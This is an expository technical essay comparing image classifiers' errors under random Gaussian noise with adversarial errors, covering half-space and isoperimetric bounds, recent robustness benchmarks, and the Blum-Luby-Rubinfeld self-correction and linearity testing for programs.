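Ford and colleagues also looked at single images. When they added noise with σ = 0.08 to a photograph of a panda, the ordinary ImageNet network labelled 0.1% of the noisy copies "miniature poodle". For that rate, the half-space rule predicts a poodle error at distance 0.246 from the clean image, and a search aimed at the poodle label found one at 0.189. A typical noisy copy was about 31 away. A two-dimensional slice through the clean image, the error from the search and one of the random errors showed both errors in the same connected region, whose edge looked almost straight.

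The prediction covers only the poodle label. A search for any wrong label found "indri", a kind of lemur, at a distance of 0.024. A half-space at that distance would contain 38% of the noisy copies, so either the network often misclassifies the noisy panda as an indri, or the indri region is not much like a half-space.

A CIFAR-10 image gave a rougher match. With σ = 0.04, the network labelled 0.21% of the noisy copies "frog", and the search found a frog error at 0.159. (The caption prints a prediction of 0.081, but the formula gives 0.114.)

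Not every slice looks so simple. One was more complicated, with different labels for the search error and the random error. In another, through the clean image and two random errors, the boundary did not seem to come near the clean image. This second slice would look the same if the errors filled a half-space, because a plane through the clean image and two random errors hardly tilts toward the nearest error, so the boundary looks much farther away in the slice than it is.

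### A theorem about noisy copies

All these measurements start from the clean image. For a search that starts from a noisy copy, Ford and colleagues could use the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, which Christer Borell published in 1975. By this theorem, among all sets that contain a given share of the noisy copies, half-spaces gain the smallest additional share when every point within a fixed distance is added, as caps do on the sphere.

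A half-space with share μ has its boundary at distance −σΦ⁻¹(μ) from the centre. Adding all points within t moves the boundary t closer, which raises the share to Φ(Φ⁻¹(μ) + t/σ). Every other error set with noise error rate μ, whatever its shape, gains at least as much. For t = −σΦ⁻¹(μ) the raised share is Φ(0) = 1/2, so at least half of the noisy copies are within that distance of an error. In other words, whenever μ is below one half,

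median distance from a noisy copy to the nearest error ≤ −σΦ⁻¹(μ).

In the example with σ = 0.1 and a 1% error rate, the bound is 0.23. If the errors form a half-space, adding all points within that distance raises its share from 1% to exactly 50%. If the 1% is split equally between two half-spaces on opposite sides of the image, their combined share rises to 80%.

Ford and colleagues measured how close real networks come to this bound by drawing 1,000 noisy copies of each test image, running a 200-step search from each copy and taking the median distance. All five networks were close to the bound, so at a given noise error rate there was little room to move the errors farther from the noisy copies. The adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network had larger distances mainly because it made fewer errors in noise.

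By the bound, a median distance above 5 at σ = 0.6 requires an error rate below 10⁻¹⁵. Yet on ImageNet, a change of length 5 is almost invisible, even when a search picks the change that most reduces a standard measure of visual similarity.

### The clean image is a different starting point

The theorem concerns typical noisy copies and gives no useful limit on the distance from the clean image to the nearest error. The earlier example with n = 3,072 and σ = 0.1 shows this. Its errors are all the points more than 5.71 from a clean image x. The length of the noise averages 5.54, with a standard deviation of about σ/√2 ≈ 0.07, so about 1% of the noisy copies are errors and most of the others are close to an error. But the nearest error to x is 5.71 away, about 25 times the distance that the half-space rule gives for the same error rate.

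Any error set with a 1% noise error rate must have a point within about 5.71 of x, since otherwise it would contain too few of the noisy copies. The error rate alone implies no tighter bound, and 5.71 is longer than a typical noise vector. Ford and colleagues find errors much closer, at 0.2 from clean photographs. That closeness is therefore an empirical regularity of trained networks, and it depends on the shape of their error sets.

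The boundary doesn't have to be perfectly flat for this. It is enough that the region with some wrong label is convex, meaning that it contains the whole straight line between any two of its points. Let p be the region's closest point to x, at distance d, and draw the flat surface through p at right angles to the line from x to p. The whole region must lie on the far side. If it had a point q on the near side, the line from p to q would also belong to the region, and its first stretch would be closer to x than p is. The region therefore fits inside a half-space at distance d. If it contains a share μ of the noisy copies, with μ below one half, then μ ≤ Φ(−d/σ), which rearranges to

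d ≤ −σΦ⁻¹(μ).

A convex region is thus at least as close to the clean image as the half-space rule predicts. This argument does not apply to the errors beyond 5.71, because they surround a hole and so do not form a convex region.

An experiment in the appendix of Ford and colleagues helps to tell these cases apart. They took a CIFAR-10 image and added noise with σ = 0.05, which made an ordinary network misclassify about 1.7% of the noisy copies. The rule predicts that the nearest error is 0.11 from the clean image, and the search found one at 0.12. They then averaged many noisy images that the network misclassified. Each was about 2.8 from the clean image, but their average was only 0.33 away, and the network still misclassified it.

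A half-space error region explains this well. Each random error has moved a little toward the boundary, and the rest of its movement is in directions that don't affect the classification. Averaging cancels that other movement and keeps the shared part. If the errors had surrounded the clean image, their average would have been close to it, where the network is right. The test covers only one image, but it is direct and needs no gradients.

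### Noise training and adversarial training

If the two kinds of error are so closely linked, training against one should help with the other. It did for the CIFAR-10 networks. Training on noise and training on adversarial examples each increased both the noise level that causes 1% errors and the distance to the nearest error. Noise training had the larger effect on the noise level, and adversarial training on the distance. (Mądry and colleagues' digit network is an exception, which the next section takes up.)

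Noise training still left many errors in noise, however. Ford and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network on images with σ = 0.15 and tested it on new images with the same noise. It classified 99.9% of the noisy training images correctly but only 77.5% of the noisy test images, while an ordinary network gets about 95% of clean test images right. At σ = 0.25, test accuracy fell to 62.2%.

The errors were spread across many images rather than concentrated in a few difficult ones. For a network trained and tested at σ = 0.1, about 40% of the test images had a noise error rate of at least one in a thousand. The isoperimetric bound implies that at least half of the noisy copies of each of these images are within 0.31 of an error.

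Testing with random noise can also expose defences that only seem to work. A defence can make the gradient useless to an attacker without removing any errors, so a gradient search fails and the model looks robust. Random noise needs no gradient, so hiding the gradient does not improve accuracy on noisy images. Ford and colleagues tested six published ImageNet defences that other researchers had already broken (seven if random resizing and random padding are counted separately). They included JPEG compression, reducing the number of colour levels and a network that removes noise. None of the defences improved accuracy in Gaussian noise.

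The link is weaker for other kinds of damage to an image. Ford and colleagues ran their CIFAR-10 networks on a standard benchmark that includes blur, weather effects and digital distortions as well as noise, each at five strengths. These are some of the accuracies, averaged over the five strengths except in the last row:

| Corruption | Ordinary | Adversarial training | Noise up to 0.1 | Noise up to 0.4 |
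|---|---|---|---|---|
| All except Gaussian noise | 76.3% | 80.9% | 81.2% | 74.7% |
| Shot noise (grain, as in low light) | 59.3% | 82.8% | 91.8% | 84.6% |
| Pixelation | 74.0% | 85.3% | 89.0% | 81.2% |
| Fog | 90.4% | 72.7% | 71.5% | 51.8% |
| Low contrast | 92.2% | 77.0% | 58.9% | 41.5% |
| Low contrast, strongest | 85.7% | 55.3% | 19.4% | 18.0% |

Both methods helped a great deal with grain and pixelation but did serious harm on fog and low contrast. The stronger noise training brought the overall average below that of the ordinary network. A likely reason is that fog and low contrast shrink the differences between neighbouring parts of a picture, and a network trained on heavy noise has learned to ignore faint differences.

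A network that does well on Gaussian noise can still fail when the noisy images change slightly. The noise-trained ImageNet network labelled 57% of the images correctly under the benchmark's strongest Gaussian noise. When Ford and colleagues used the benchmark's published files, which store the noisy images as JPEGs, its accuracy dropped to 10%, even though people can barely see the difference between the two versions.

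### Where test errors and adversarial errors lie

It is hard to judge whether an error on a photograph is excusable, because nobody can compute the true boundary between cats and dogs. Kindermans and Staats (2022), in *When adversarial examples are excusable*, avoided this problem by inventing a task with exact labels. Each 60 × 60 image shows a curve, and the label is whether the curve crosses itself. A program draws the curve from a list of numbers and computes the label.

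A standard image network trained on 66 million such pictures, with no repeats, got 98.75% of new pictures right. The difficulty of a picture was measured by searching for the smallest change to its underlying list of numbers that changed the true answer. By this measure, 6% of ordinary pictures were extremely close to the true boundary, compared with 53% of the misclassified ones. Most test errors were on curves that nearly touch or barely cross, which people find hard too.

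An adversarial search, by contrast, cut accuracy to 12.86% when it could change the pixels by a total length of 0.15, which is very hard to see. The pictures that the network then got wrong were no closer to the true boundary than ordinary ones, and many had an obvious crossing that the network missed. But when the search could change only the curve itself, so that the result was still a clean drawing of some curve, accuracy never fell below 94.8%.

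Most of the adversarial errors are therefore just outside the set of pictures that the program can draw, and clean test accuracy does not reveal them. Accuracy on noisy copies might reveal them, because noisy copies are also outside that set.

Kindermans and Staats then trained the network with Gaussian noise of σ = 0.08, and accuracy under the same attack rose from 12.86% to 92.84%. The remaining adversarial errors were mostly near the true boundary, much like the test errors. The half-space rule makes this improvement less surprising. At σ = 0.08, a nearest-error distance of 0.15 corresponds to a noise error rate of 3%, so the attack should fail on any picture with a lower rate. With unlimited, exactly labelled pictures, a network can reach such rates on new pictures. The CIFAR-10 networks had only 50,000 training images, and their noise accuracy generalized to test images much less well.

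Kindermans and Staats do not expect their success to transfer fully to photographs. There is too little data, many photographs have no single correct label, and one of their tests suggests that noise training gets harder as images grow. On pictures of 120 × 120 pixels, the noise-trained network was still 96.5% accurate under changes of length 0.15. But these pictures have four times as many pixels as the small ones, so a change of the same size per pixel has length 0.30. At that length accuracy was 88.5%, lower than for the small pictures. Kindermans and Staats predict that with more images and cleaner labels, noise training on ImageNet would work somewhat better, but adversarial examples would remain.

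### Recent vision models

The best image classifiers are now much more accurate under noise than the older networks that Ford and colleagues tested. Kim, Kawano and colleagues (2025), in *Unlocking Noise-Resistant Vision*, tested 1,174 ImageNet models under strong Gaussian noise, with σ between 0.2 and 0.44. One of the strongest models fell from 87.4% accuracy on clean images to 77.3% on noisy ones. A small model fell from 78.4% to 30.5%, so accuracy on clean images is a poor guide to accuracy under noise.

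Part of the difference comes from the first layer. Models that first combine larger patches of the image lost less accuracy, as did models that take smaller images. Kim and colleagues attribute this to averaging, which keeps the shared brightness of a k × k block of pixels but only 1/k² of the noise energy. Shrinking a picture before classifying it has a similar effect.

Large models that answer questions about images can keep their accuracy under mild noise. In *Fitting Vision Adapters at Frontier Scales* (2026), the language model GLM-5.3, fitted with a component that lets it take in images, scored 62.9% on MMMU-Pro, a set of difficult questions about pictures. It scored 63.2% with noise of σ = 0.10 on the pictures, which is no measurable change. Stronger corruption still lowers accuracy. In *Latent Denoising Improves Visual Alignment in Large Multimodal Models* (2026), an older open model,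 LLaVA, dropped from 61.9% to 57.4% on another question set under the most severe noise. Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) found in *Robustness of Vision Foundation Models to Common Perturbations* that six large vision models from OpenAI and Meta were generally not robust to everyday edits such as JPEG compression and brightness changes.

Adversarial tests remain much harder. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 186 adversarially trained classifiers with ordinary ones. On CIFAR-10, the best adversarially trained classifier was right on 87.3% of the images when AutoAttack could make any change of length up to 0.5. If the half-space rule held for a model, a nearest error at distance 0.5 would mean an error rate of about 3 in 10 million under noise with σ = 0.1. On ImageNet, with changes of up to 4/255 per colour value, the best figure was 62.1%. That network got 78.8% of clean images right,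 against 91.0% for the best ordinary model. The newest classifier in the comparison dates from 2024.

Models that answer questions about images are vulnerable too. In *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models*, Fox, Buchanan and Papadopoulos (2025) attacked LLaVA-1.5 and Llama 3.2 Vision with projected gradient descent, and both lost accuracy. Llama was less accurate on clean images but lost less accuracy under attack.

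*Beyond Accuracy* (Hesse, Bağcı and colleagues, 2025) measured robustness to adversarial changes and robustness to corruption in 326 ImageNet models, each as a share of the model's clean accuracy, and found no significant correlation between the two. Ford and colleagues had expected them to improve together. In 11 matched pairs, adversarial training raised the share of clean accuracy kept under gradient attacks from 0.12 to 0.52, but the share kept under corruption went from 0.66 to 0.62, a difference that could be due to chance.

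This corruption score averages over blur, weather and other effects, so it does not contradict the narrower link with Gaussian noise. The table of CIFAR-10 results showed that gains on noise can come with losses on fog. A group of 19 models with a newer training recipe is harder to reconcile with the link. They scored 0.47 under attack and only 0.06 under corruption, compared with 0.12 and 0.50 for ordinary training. Because they resist gradient attacks but do badly under corruption, they look like the failed defences that Ford and colleagues tested. But Hesse and colleagues also tried AutoAttack, which is harder to mislead with useless gradients, and report very similar conclusions overall.

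*PRBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives the cleanest recent comparison of the two training methods, using 229 models trained under common conditions. The table shows its results for one network design on CIFAR-10. The noise is uniform, up to the stated amount per colour value, and the two noise columns count only images that the network classifies correctly without noise.

| Training | Clean accuracy | Right in noise of ±0.03 | Right in noise of ±0.12 | Accuracy under gradient attack |
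|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.9% | 97.6% | 47.1% | 0.0% |
| Uniform noise | 94.2% | 99.1% | 70.5% | 0.05% |
| Adversarial | 83.8% | 99.6% | 94.9% | 49.5% |

Among images that each network labeled correctly without noise, adversarial training gave better accuracy in noise than noise training did. When the images each network got wrong without noise are also counted, the noise-trained network was more accurate in mild noise, at about 93% compared with about 84% for the adversarially trained one. In strong noise, the adversarially trained network was more accurate, at about 80% compared with about 66%.

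The half-space rule predicts the 0.05% in the last column, so that figure is consistent with the link between noise errors and nearby errors. Uniform noise of ±0.03 has a standard deviation of about 0.017. Even if the network erred on only one noisy copy in a million, the nearest error would be about 0.08 away under the rule. An attacker who may change each of the 3,072 colour values by 0.03 can move the image by 1.66, 20 times as far.

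## Networks that withstand random noise and fail a chosen change

When a network errs on some noisy copies of an image, there is usually an error close to the image itself. *How Adversarial Attacks Can Disrupt Seemingly Stable Accurate Classifiers* (Sutton, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) found that the converse is false for ordinary networks, which can have an error close to an image and still classify its noisy copies correctly. For most of the paper's images, the network withstood thousands of random changes much larger than a chosen change that fooled it. A quick test with random noise therefore can't show that an image is safe.

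### Two thousand random changes against one chosen change

Sutton and colleagues split CIFAR-10 into 45 tasks with two classes each, such as aeroplanes against cats, and trained a network for each. To attack an image, they computed the gradient of the loss once and tried 256 evenly spaced steps along it, up to a length of 5. The attack length was the shortest step that changed the predicted label.

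They then drew 2,000 random changes from a ball centered on the image, with a radius of 1, 2, 5 or 10 times the attack length. In 3,072 dimensions, nearly all of a ball's volume lies just under its surface, so almost every random change was nearly as long as the radius. An image counted as broken if any of the 2,000 changes altered its label.

The attack succeeded on about 90% of the test images that the networks had classified correctly. Of these vulnerable images, random changes up to five times the attack length broke only 2.6%, and changes up to ten times as long broke 41%. These figures are medians over nine of the tasks, and the tasks differed a lot. At ten times the attack length, the share of broken images ranged from 5% to 59% over all 45. (The text of the paper gives 79.48% as the average success rate of the attack on test images, but the results in its table average about 90%.)

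The contrast was even greater on ImageNet, where each image has 150,528 colour values. Sutton and colleagues attacked two standard pre-trained networks and succeeded on 94% and 97% of the images. Random changes ten times as long as the attack's changes caused errors on 2.5% and 1.4% of the vulnerable images.

### Why short noise misses a flat boundary

Sutton and colleagues prove that this is what to expect near a flat boundary. Let x lie at distance d from the boundary, and draw a point at random from the ball of radius r around x, where r is at least d. Their Theorem 1 gives

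P(the point is across the boundary) ≤ ½(1 − d²/r²)^(n/2).

The part of the ball beyond the boundary is a cap that fits inside half of a smaller ball, which has radius √(r² − d²) and is centred at the boundary point closest to x. A ball's volume is proportional to the nth power of its radius, so half of the smaller ball has ½(√(r² − d²)/r)ⁿ times the volume of the original ball, which is the bound.

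If r is a fixed multiple of d, the bound shrinks exponentially as n grows. For r = 5d, it is ½ × 0.96^(n/2), which is about 0.47 in 3 dimensions and 3 × 10⁻²⁸ in 3,072. Sutton and colleagues conclude that random sampling is a hopelessly inefficient way to detect nearby errors, and they make the same criticism of methods that use noise to certify robustness.

However, the bound's exponential decline with n depends on holding the ratio r/d fixed. Gaussian noise with a fixed σ per coordinate has a length of about σ√n. With r = σ√n, the bound approaches ½e^(−d²/(2σ²)), which doesn't depend on n, as in the half-space rule. For CIFAR-10 images and a flat boundary, 1% of the noisy copies are errors when the noise is about 24 times as long as the distance to the nearest error. When the noise is only five times as long as that distance, there should be almost no errors. Errors can therefore be rare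 in short noise even though noise errors predict adversarial ones, as Ford and colleagues found, because the half-space rule implies both.

Sutton and colleagues also describe an artificial task in which fixed-length noise does find errors in any dimension. They cut an n-dimensional ball of radius 1 in half and make each half a class, with the classifier's boundary along the cut. A typical point is about 1/√n from the boundary, and a random change of length 1 moves it about 1/√n in that direction. Both distances shrink together as n grows, so about a quarter of these random changes alter the label in high dimensions. If the halves are pulled apart so that each is 0.1 from the boundary, the paper's upper bound on that fraction is 5 in 100 million for 3,072 dimensions. The gap between the classes makes the classifier safer, but it also makes a test with noise of this length unlikely to reveal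 the remaining danger.

### The √n law and curved boundaries

Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, had already asked how far one must move in a random direction to change a label. Suppose an input x lies at distance d from a flat boundary. Let w be the unit vector pointing from x straight to the boundary, and let v be a random unit vector. Moving x a distance t along v brings it closer to the boundary by t(v·w), so it reaches the boundary at t = d/(v·w). When the number of dimensions n is large, v·w is typically about 1/√n in size, so the distance to the boundary along a random direction is typically about √n times d (the √n law). In 3,072 dimensions, a random line through x crosses the boundary within 82d of x half the time, counting both directions along the line.

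They also considered an attacker who can only make changes within a random subspace of m dimensions. The shortest successful change is then about √(n/m) times as long as the shortest one overall. If m is 1% of n, the change is only about ten times as long.

In experiments on four networks trained on MNIST, CIFAR-10 or ImageNet, the average measured length was between 1.00 and 1.10 times the predicted length. The smallest subspaces tested had a hundredth of all the dimensions, so the results do not directly cover purely random noise, where m = 1. The attacker's directions do not have to look random. Fawzi and colleagues changed the label a network gave a photograph by adding copies of the words "NIPS", "SPAIN" and "2016" that were too faint to see.

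The law also holds for curved boundaries, provided that they curve very little. To measure curvature, Fawzi and colleagues fit the largest possible ball against each point of the boundary, on each side, without letting it cross. The curvature κ is 1/R, where R is the radius of the smallest of these balls. A flat boundary allows balls of any size, so its curvature is zero. For purely random directions, their condition is

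κd ≤ 0.2/(ζn),

where ζ is a constant of at least 1 that grows with the confidence required. In words, R must be at least 5ζn times the nearest-error distance.

The factor of n in this condition comes from the sideways movement that noise causes. Suppose the boundary bends around x like the inside of a large sphere of radius R. Moving x sideways by s brings it closer to the boundary by about s²/(2R). Noise moves x almost entirely sideways, and at the noise lengths that matter, s is of order √n·d. The distance to the boundary therefore shrinks by an amount of order nd²/R, which is small compared with d only if R is much larger than nd.

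The constant makes the theorem much stricter than this estimate. At 80% confidence with two classes, ζ is about 1,090, and for CIFAR-10 images R would have to be about 17 million times d. By the rough estimate, a few thousand times d would be enough for noise 24 times as long as d. Fawzi and colleagues could not measure κ for real networks, so they looked at two-dimensional slices and found the boundaries nearly flat except where several classes meet.

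### More errors than a flat boundary allows

Although random changes broke few images in the experiments of Sutton and colleagues, they broke far more than Theorem 1 allows if the attack length is the true distance to a flat boundary:

| Noise length ÷ attack length | Highest possible error rate | Highest chance of an error in 2,000 tries | CIFAR-10 images broken |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10⁻¹⁹² | below 10⁻¹⁸⁸ | 0.17% |
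| 5 | 3 × 10⁻²⁸ | 6 × 10⁻²⁵ | 2.6% |
| 10 | 10⁻⁷ | 0.02% | 41% |

One possible explanation is that the attack missed closer errors because it computed the gradient only once, at the original image, and then followed a straight line.

If the boundary is flat, the error rate under noise determines how large the overestimate would have to be. An image has an even chance of breaking in 2,000 tries when its error rate is about 0.035%. With noise ten times as long as the attack, that rate puts the boundary at 0.61 times the attack length. The attack would therefore have to be at least about 1.6 times too long on roughly 41% of the images. On the 2.6% that broke with noise five times as long as the attack, it would have to be about 3.3 times too long. The 1.6 figure is easy to believe, since Carlini and colleagues found individual overestimates of 1.4 to 1.7 even with a search that recomputed the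 gradient at every step.

Sutton and colleagues give enough detail on two images to try the same calculation:

| Image | Attack length | Noise length | Errors in 2,000 | Flat-boundary distance | Overestimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 1.94 | 19.41 | 83 | 0.61 | 3.2 times |
| Aeroplane | 0.39 | 3.92 | 4 | 0.20 | 1.9 times |

Even the four errors on the aeroplane are enough to estimate the distance fairly well. If the boundary is flat, it is between 0.18 and 0.23 away, at 95% confidence. Both images illustrate cases where random noise did cause errors, so their overestimates are probably larger than usual.

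The length of the attack is not always the distance to the nearest error, and showing this requires no assumption about the boundary. Sutton and colleagues drew random changes no longer than the attack, and these caused errors on 0.26% of the vulnerable test images in the task of telling birds from cats, and on 1.8% in one task with traffic signs. The attack may have missed these closer errors partly because it tried lengths about 0.02 apart, which is too coarse for images almost on the boundary.

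But curvature could also explain the extra errors. For the cat, suppose that the nearest error is 1.94 away and that the boundary is part of a sphere of radius about 140 that encloses the image. Noise of length 19.41 then brings the boundary 1.33 closer, to 0.61, and produces the same 4% of errors. Because the radius is 72 times the attack length, the boundary would look nearly flat close to the image, but it is far too curved for the √n law to hold.

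Averaging the 83 misclassified copies of the cat, as Ford and colleagues did with another image, would distinguish between the two explanations. The network should misclassify the average if the boundary is flat and 0.61 away, but classify it correctly if the boundary is the large sphere. Sutton and colleagues do not report such a test. An overestimate seems more likely to be the main cause, because Ford and colleagues used a stronger search on CIFAR-10 networks and found distances close to the flat-boundary prediction.

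The ImageNet results are harder to explain this way. A flat boundary would require an overestimate by a factor of about 11 on the images that broke. The coarse spacing of the attack lengths may account for some of these images, but curvature or the many neighbouring classes could also contribute.

The attack's weakness also matters for their conclusion that training on noisy images does little against adversarial examples. They trained networks with random changes of length up to 3.2, 16 or 32, and the attack still succeeded on most images. But the attack could use any length up to 5 and still count as a success, so the success rate can miss a large increase in the distance to the nearest error. For birds and cats, the average attack length on test images rose from 0.37 with ordinary training to 0.95 with the strongest noise, while accuracy fell from 85% to 79%. For aeroplanes and cars, the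 average length fell from 1.25 to 1.18 and accuracy from 96% to 85%. Sutton and colleagues suggest that any increase may come from the lost accuracy, because images close to the boundary drop out of the average once the network gets them wrong. That could explain part of the rise for birds and cats, but their figures do not show how much.

### What a clean noise test proves

Suppose a network correctly labels all m independent noisy copies of an image. If its noise error rate is μ, the chance of this is (1 − μ)^m, or about e^(−μm). At μ = 3/m, the chance is about 5%, so the error rate is below about 3/m with 95% confidence. For 2,000 copies, this limit is 0.15%.

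The test gives no information about errors rarer than that, however close they are to the image. The first network on the concentric spheres had such errors, and testing it on millions of random points did not reveal them.

A test that finds no errors under random noise gives a bound on the distance to the nearest error only with an assumption about the shape of the error set. If the boundary is flat, an error rate below 0.15% means that a CIFAR-10 image's nearest error is farther away than about a nineteenth of the noise length. Guaranteeing a tenth of the noise length would take about 200 million noisy copies with no errors, and guaranteeing a fifth would take more than 10²⁸.

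Finding the boundary takes much less computation with longer noise than with more samples. Noise five times as long as the distance to an error practically never produces that error, but noise 24 times as long produces it in about one copy in 100. This works only if the label is still correct at that noise level and the boundary stays flat over the longer distance. For an error at distance 1, the noise would have σ of about 0.43 on every colour value, enough to make many small photographs hard to recognize.

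*Robustness of neural networks to random noise perturbations of their inputs* (Levene and Harris, 2026) proposes a noise test that needs only the network's outputs. The test suggests a high-probability limit on the network's average squared error under random input changes of a given size. Such a limit does not cover a change that someone has chosen.

The error rate under noise is the right measure for some purposes. In *PRBench*, Zhang and colleagues argue that many applications only need the risk of an error to stay below an acceptable level. This is reasonable for a camera with a grainy sensor, because no attacker chooses the noise. In *Probabilistic Adversarial Training*, Zhang, Zhao and Khastgir (2026) train networks directly to lower this error rate. Their method generates adversarial examples but gives less weight to the most extreme ones, so that guarding against the worst case does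 not raise the network's error rate under random changes.

### A digit network with the opposite weakness

A network can also resist small chosen changes and do badly in noise. Mądry and colleagues trained their MNIST network to withstand any change of up to 0.3 per pixel, and it does so on most digits. Ford and colleagues compared it with an ordinary network under several kinds of random damage:

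| Random damage | Ordinary network | Adversarially trained network |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99.2% | 98.4% |
| Gaussian noise, σ = 0.3 | 96.9% | 78.2% |
| Pepper noise, which replaces random pixels | 81.4% | 27.5% |
| Gaussian noise within the 100 directions in which digits vary most | 63.3% | 47.1% |
| Random warping of the image | 89.5% | 93.2% |

This is probably because the network has learned to threshold the pixels, treating each one as black or white. Most MNIST pixels are close to 0 or 1, and a change of at most 0.3 cannot push a pixel from 0 or 1 across a threshold of 0.5, so thresholding removes the attack's changes.

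Gaussian noise has no such limit. With σ = 0.3, it pushes about 5% of black pixels above 0.5 and a similar share of white pixels below it. Thresholding a 784-pixel image then turns about 37 pixels from black to white or white to black. Pepper noise causes the same kind of error in more pixels.

This network does not fit the half-space rule, because its output hardly changes as the image moves slightly in one direction, then jumps when pixels cross the threshold. This also makes a gradient search unreliable. When a pixel is far from the threshold, changing it slightly has almost no effect on the output, so the gradient gives little indication of which pixels are worth flipping. The average distance of 5.0 that Gilmer and colleagues measured for this network may therefore be much too large.

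## A corrector that works for any pattern of errors: linear functions

For some functions, a corrector can repair every wrong output of a program that is usually right, even if an adversary chose which inputs it gets wrong. Blum, Luby and Rubinfeld built such correctors for several arithmetic functions in *Self-Testing/Correcting with Applications to Numerical Problems* (1993). The simplest is for linear functions.

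### Two queries and a subtraction

The inputs are the whole numbers from 0 to N − 1, with arithmetic modulo N, which means that a sum that reaches N starts again from 0, like the hours on a clock. A function f is linear if f(x + y) = f(x) + f(y) for all x and y. One example is f(x) = 7x with N = 1,000,000. The base model is a program P that should compute f but is wrong on a share μ of all inputs. To answer for x, the corrector draws r uniformly from all N inputs and computes

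P(x + r) − P(r).

The corrector repeats this with fresh draws of r and returns the most common result. For x = 123,456 and r = 900,000, the sum x + r wraps around to 23,456. A correct program returns 164,192 for this sum and 300,000 for r. The difference, modulo N, is 864,192, which is 7 × 123,456.

For every x, even one on which P is wrong, each trial is wrong with probability at most 2μ. P(r) is wrong with probability μ because r is uniform. P(x + r) is also wrong with probability μ because x + r is uniform too, since for any y exactly one r, y − x, makes x + r equal to y. So the probability that at least one of the two answers is wrong is at most 2μ. If both are right, the result is f(x + r) − f(r) = f(x).

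Suppose P is wrong on 1% of inputs, so each trial is wrong with probability at most 2%. After 11 trials, which take 22 queries, the majority can be wrong only if at least six trials were wrong. The trials are independent because each uses a fresh r, so the probability that six or more are wrong is at most 2.7 × 10⁻⁸, or about one in 37 million.

The corrector itself only adds, subtracts and compares, which is easier to get right than multiplication. Anyone with a reliable multiplication routine doesn't need P, because a linear function modulo N is multiplication by f(1). *A Guide to Self-Testing/Correcting Pairs* (Warmbrand, 2003) describes correctors based on the same idea for harder functions, including modular exponentiation and matrix multiplication. To multiply x by y, for instance, the corrector splits each number into two random parts, runs P on the four pairs of parts and adds the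 results. If P is wrong on at most one pair in 16, all four products are right at least three quarters of the time.

### The errors can be anywhere

The proof depends only on the fraction of inputs where errors occur. It doesn't assume that the errors are random or independent of each other. The randomness comes from the corrector's choice of r, so the guarantee is the same whether the errors arose by accident or someone planted them.

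For example, an adversary who expects a question about x = 123,456 could make P wrong on the 10,000 inputs from 118,456 to 128,455. P is then wrong at x and all nearby inputs, but its error rate is still 1%. A trial can fail only if r or x + r lands in this block, which happens for 20,000 of the million possible values of r. If the corrector instead drew r only from between −1,000 and 1,000, x + r would land in the block every time.

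The adversary must place the errors before the corrector draws r, because an adversary who could see r and then change P(x + r) would defeat the corrector. Mori and Itoh (1994) state this assumption in *On Checkers, Self-Testers, and Self-Debuggers*, where P's answer depends only on the current input and not on earlier queries.

In *On Optimal Testing of Linearity*, Arora, Kelman and Meir (2024) study an adversary of this kind for the related task of testing whether a function of n bits is linear. After each query, the adversary may change up to t of the function's values. Their tester works for almost every t for which testing is possible. When t is very large, it avoids predictable queries by using only random inputs.

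### What the proof needs

The proof relies on three properties:

- Each query has the same distribution whatever x is.
- An exact identity recovers f(x) from the correct answers to the queries.
- There is good evidence that P's error rate under the query distribution is small.

Only the individual queries have to be independent of x. Together, r and x + r reveal x, which is their difference.

A function f with the first two properties has a random self-reduction, a rule that recovers f(x) from values of f at random points whose individual distributions do not depend on x. If the rule uses c queries and P's error rate is at most 1/(4c), all c answers are right with probability at least 3/4. A majority vote over repeated trials can then make the probability of error arbitrarily small.

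Polynomials also have such a rule. Let f be a polynomial of degree d in several variables, with arithmetic modulo a prime larger than d + 1. The corrector draws a random direction r and queries P at x + r, x + 2r, ..., x + (d + 1)r. Each of these points is uniformly random. Along this line, f is a polynomial of degree at most d in the number of steps from x, so the corrector can recover it from d + 1 correct values and evaluate it at zero steps to get f(x). *Learning Randomized Reductions* credits this rule to Richard Lipton (1989).

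With d = 9, the rule takes ten queries, and the simple proof needs an error rate below 5%. *Near-Maximum Circuit Lower Bounds for Exponential Time with Merlin-Arthur Queries* (2026) uses a more sophisticated corrector from the 1990s. This corrector tolerates errors on a quarter of all inputs, whatever the degree, if the number system is much larger than d². For each x, it is right with probability at least 2/3, and repeating it raises that probability.

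Correction is harder when x + r may not be a permitted input, for example when inputs are lists of n zeros and ones but the function uses ordinary addition. *Local Correction of Linear Functions over the Boolean Cube* (2024) gives a corrector for this kind of setting. It tolerates a small constant error rate, perhaps one in a thousand, but its number of queries grows slightly faster than log n, while the corrector for addition modulo N needs only two per trial.

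If one-way permutations (rearrangements of bit strings that are easy to compute but hard to reverse) exist, some functions have no efficient corrector. Mori and Itoh prove this with a function that takes three n-bit strings. If the third string is not all zeros, the answer is 0. If it is all zeros, the answer is one bit of information about how to reverse a one-way permutation. A program that returns 1 in the all-zeros case and 0 otherwise is wrong on fewer than one in 2ⁿ inputs. The 0s it returns elsewhere don't help a corrector compute that bit. An efficient corrector for this program would make the permutation easy to reverse, so none exists.

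### Testing a program without an answer key

To measure P's error rate directly, one would need the correct answers, and a program that reliably gave those would make P unnecessary. The self-tester of Blum and colleagues compares P's answers with each other instead. It draws x and y uniformly and checks whether

P(x) + P(y) = P(x + y).

Let ρ be the probability that this check fails. Goldreich (2016) proves in *Lecture Notes on Linearity (Group Homomorphism) Testing* that if ρ is below 1/6, P agrees with some linear function on all but at most a 2ρ fraction of the inputs. The proof uses the corrector to construct this linear function φ, defining φ(x) as the most common value of P(x + y) − P(y) over all y.

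If P(x) is not φ(x), at least half of the values P(x + y) − P(y) differ from P(x), so the check fails at least half of the time for that x. Overall, the check fails only a fraction ρ of the time, so P and φ differ on at most a fraction 2ρ of the inputs.

For every x, the values P(x + y) − P(y) also agree strongly across random choices of y. Take two random inputs y and y′. They give the same value if the check succeeds both for the pair y and y′ − y and for the pair x + y and y′ − y. Each of these is a uniformly random pair, so two values agree with probability at least 1 − 2ρ. The probability of agreement is at most the share of the most common value, so that share is also at least 1 − 2ρ.

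It follows that φ is exactly linear. For any x and y, draw a random r. With probability at least 1 − 6ρ, all three of these equations hold:

φ(x) = P(x + r) − P(r)

φ(y) = P(r) − P(r − y)

φ(x + y) = P(x + r) − P(r − y).

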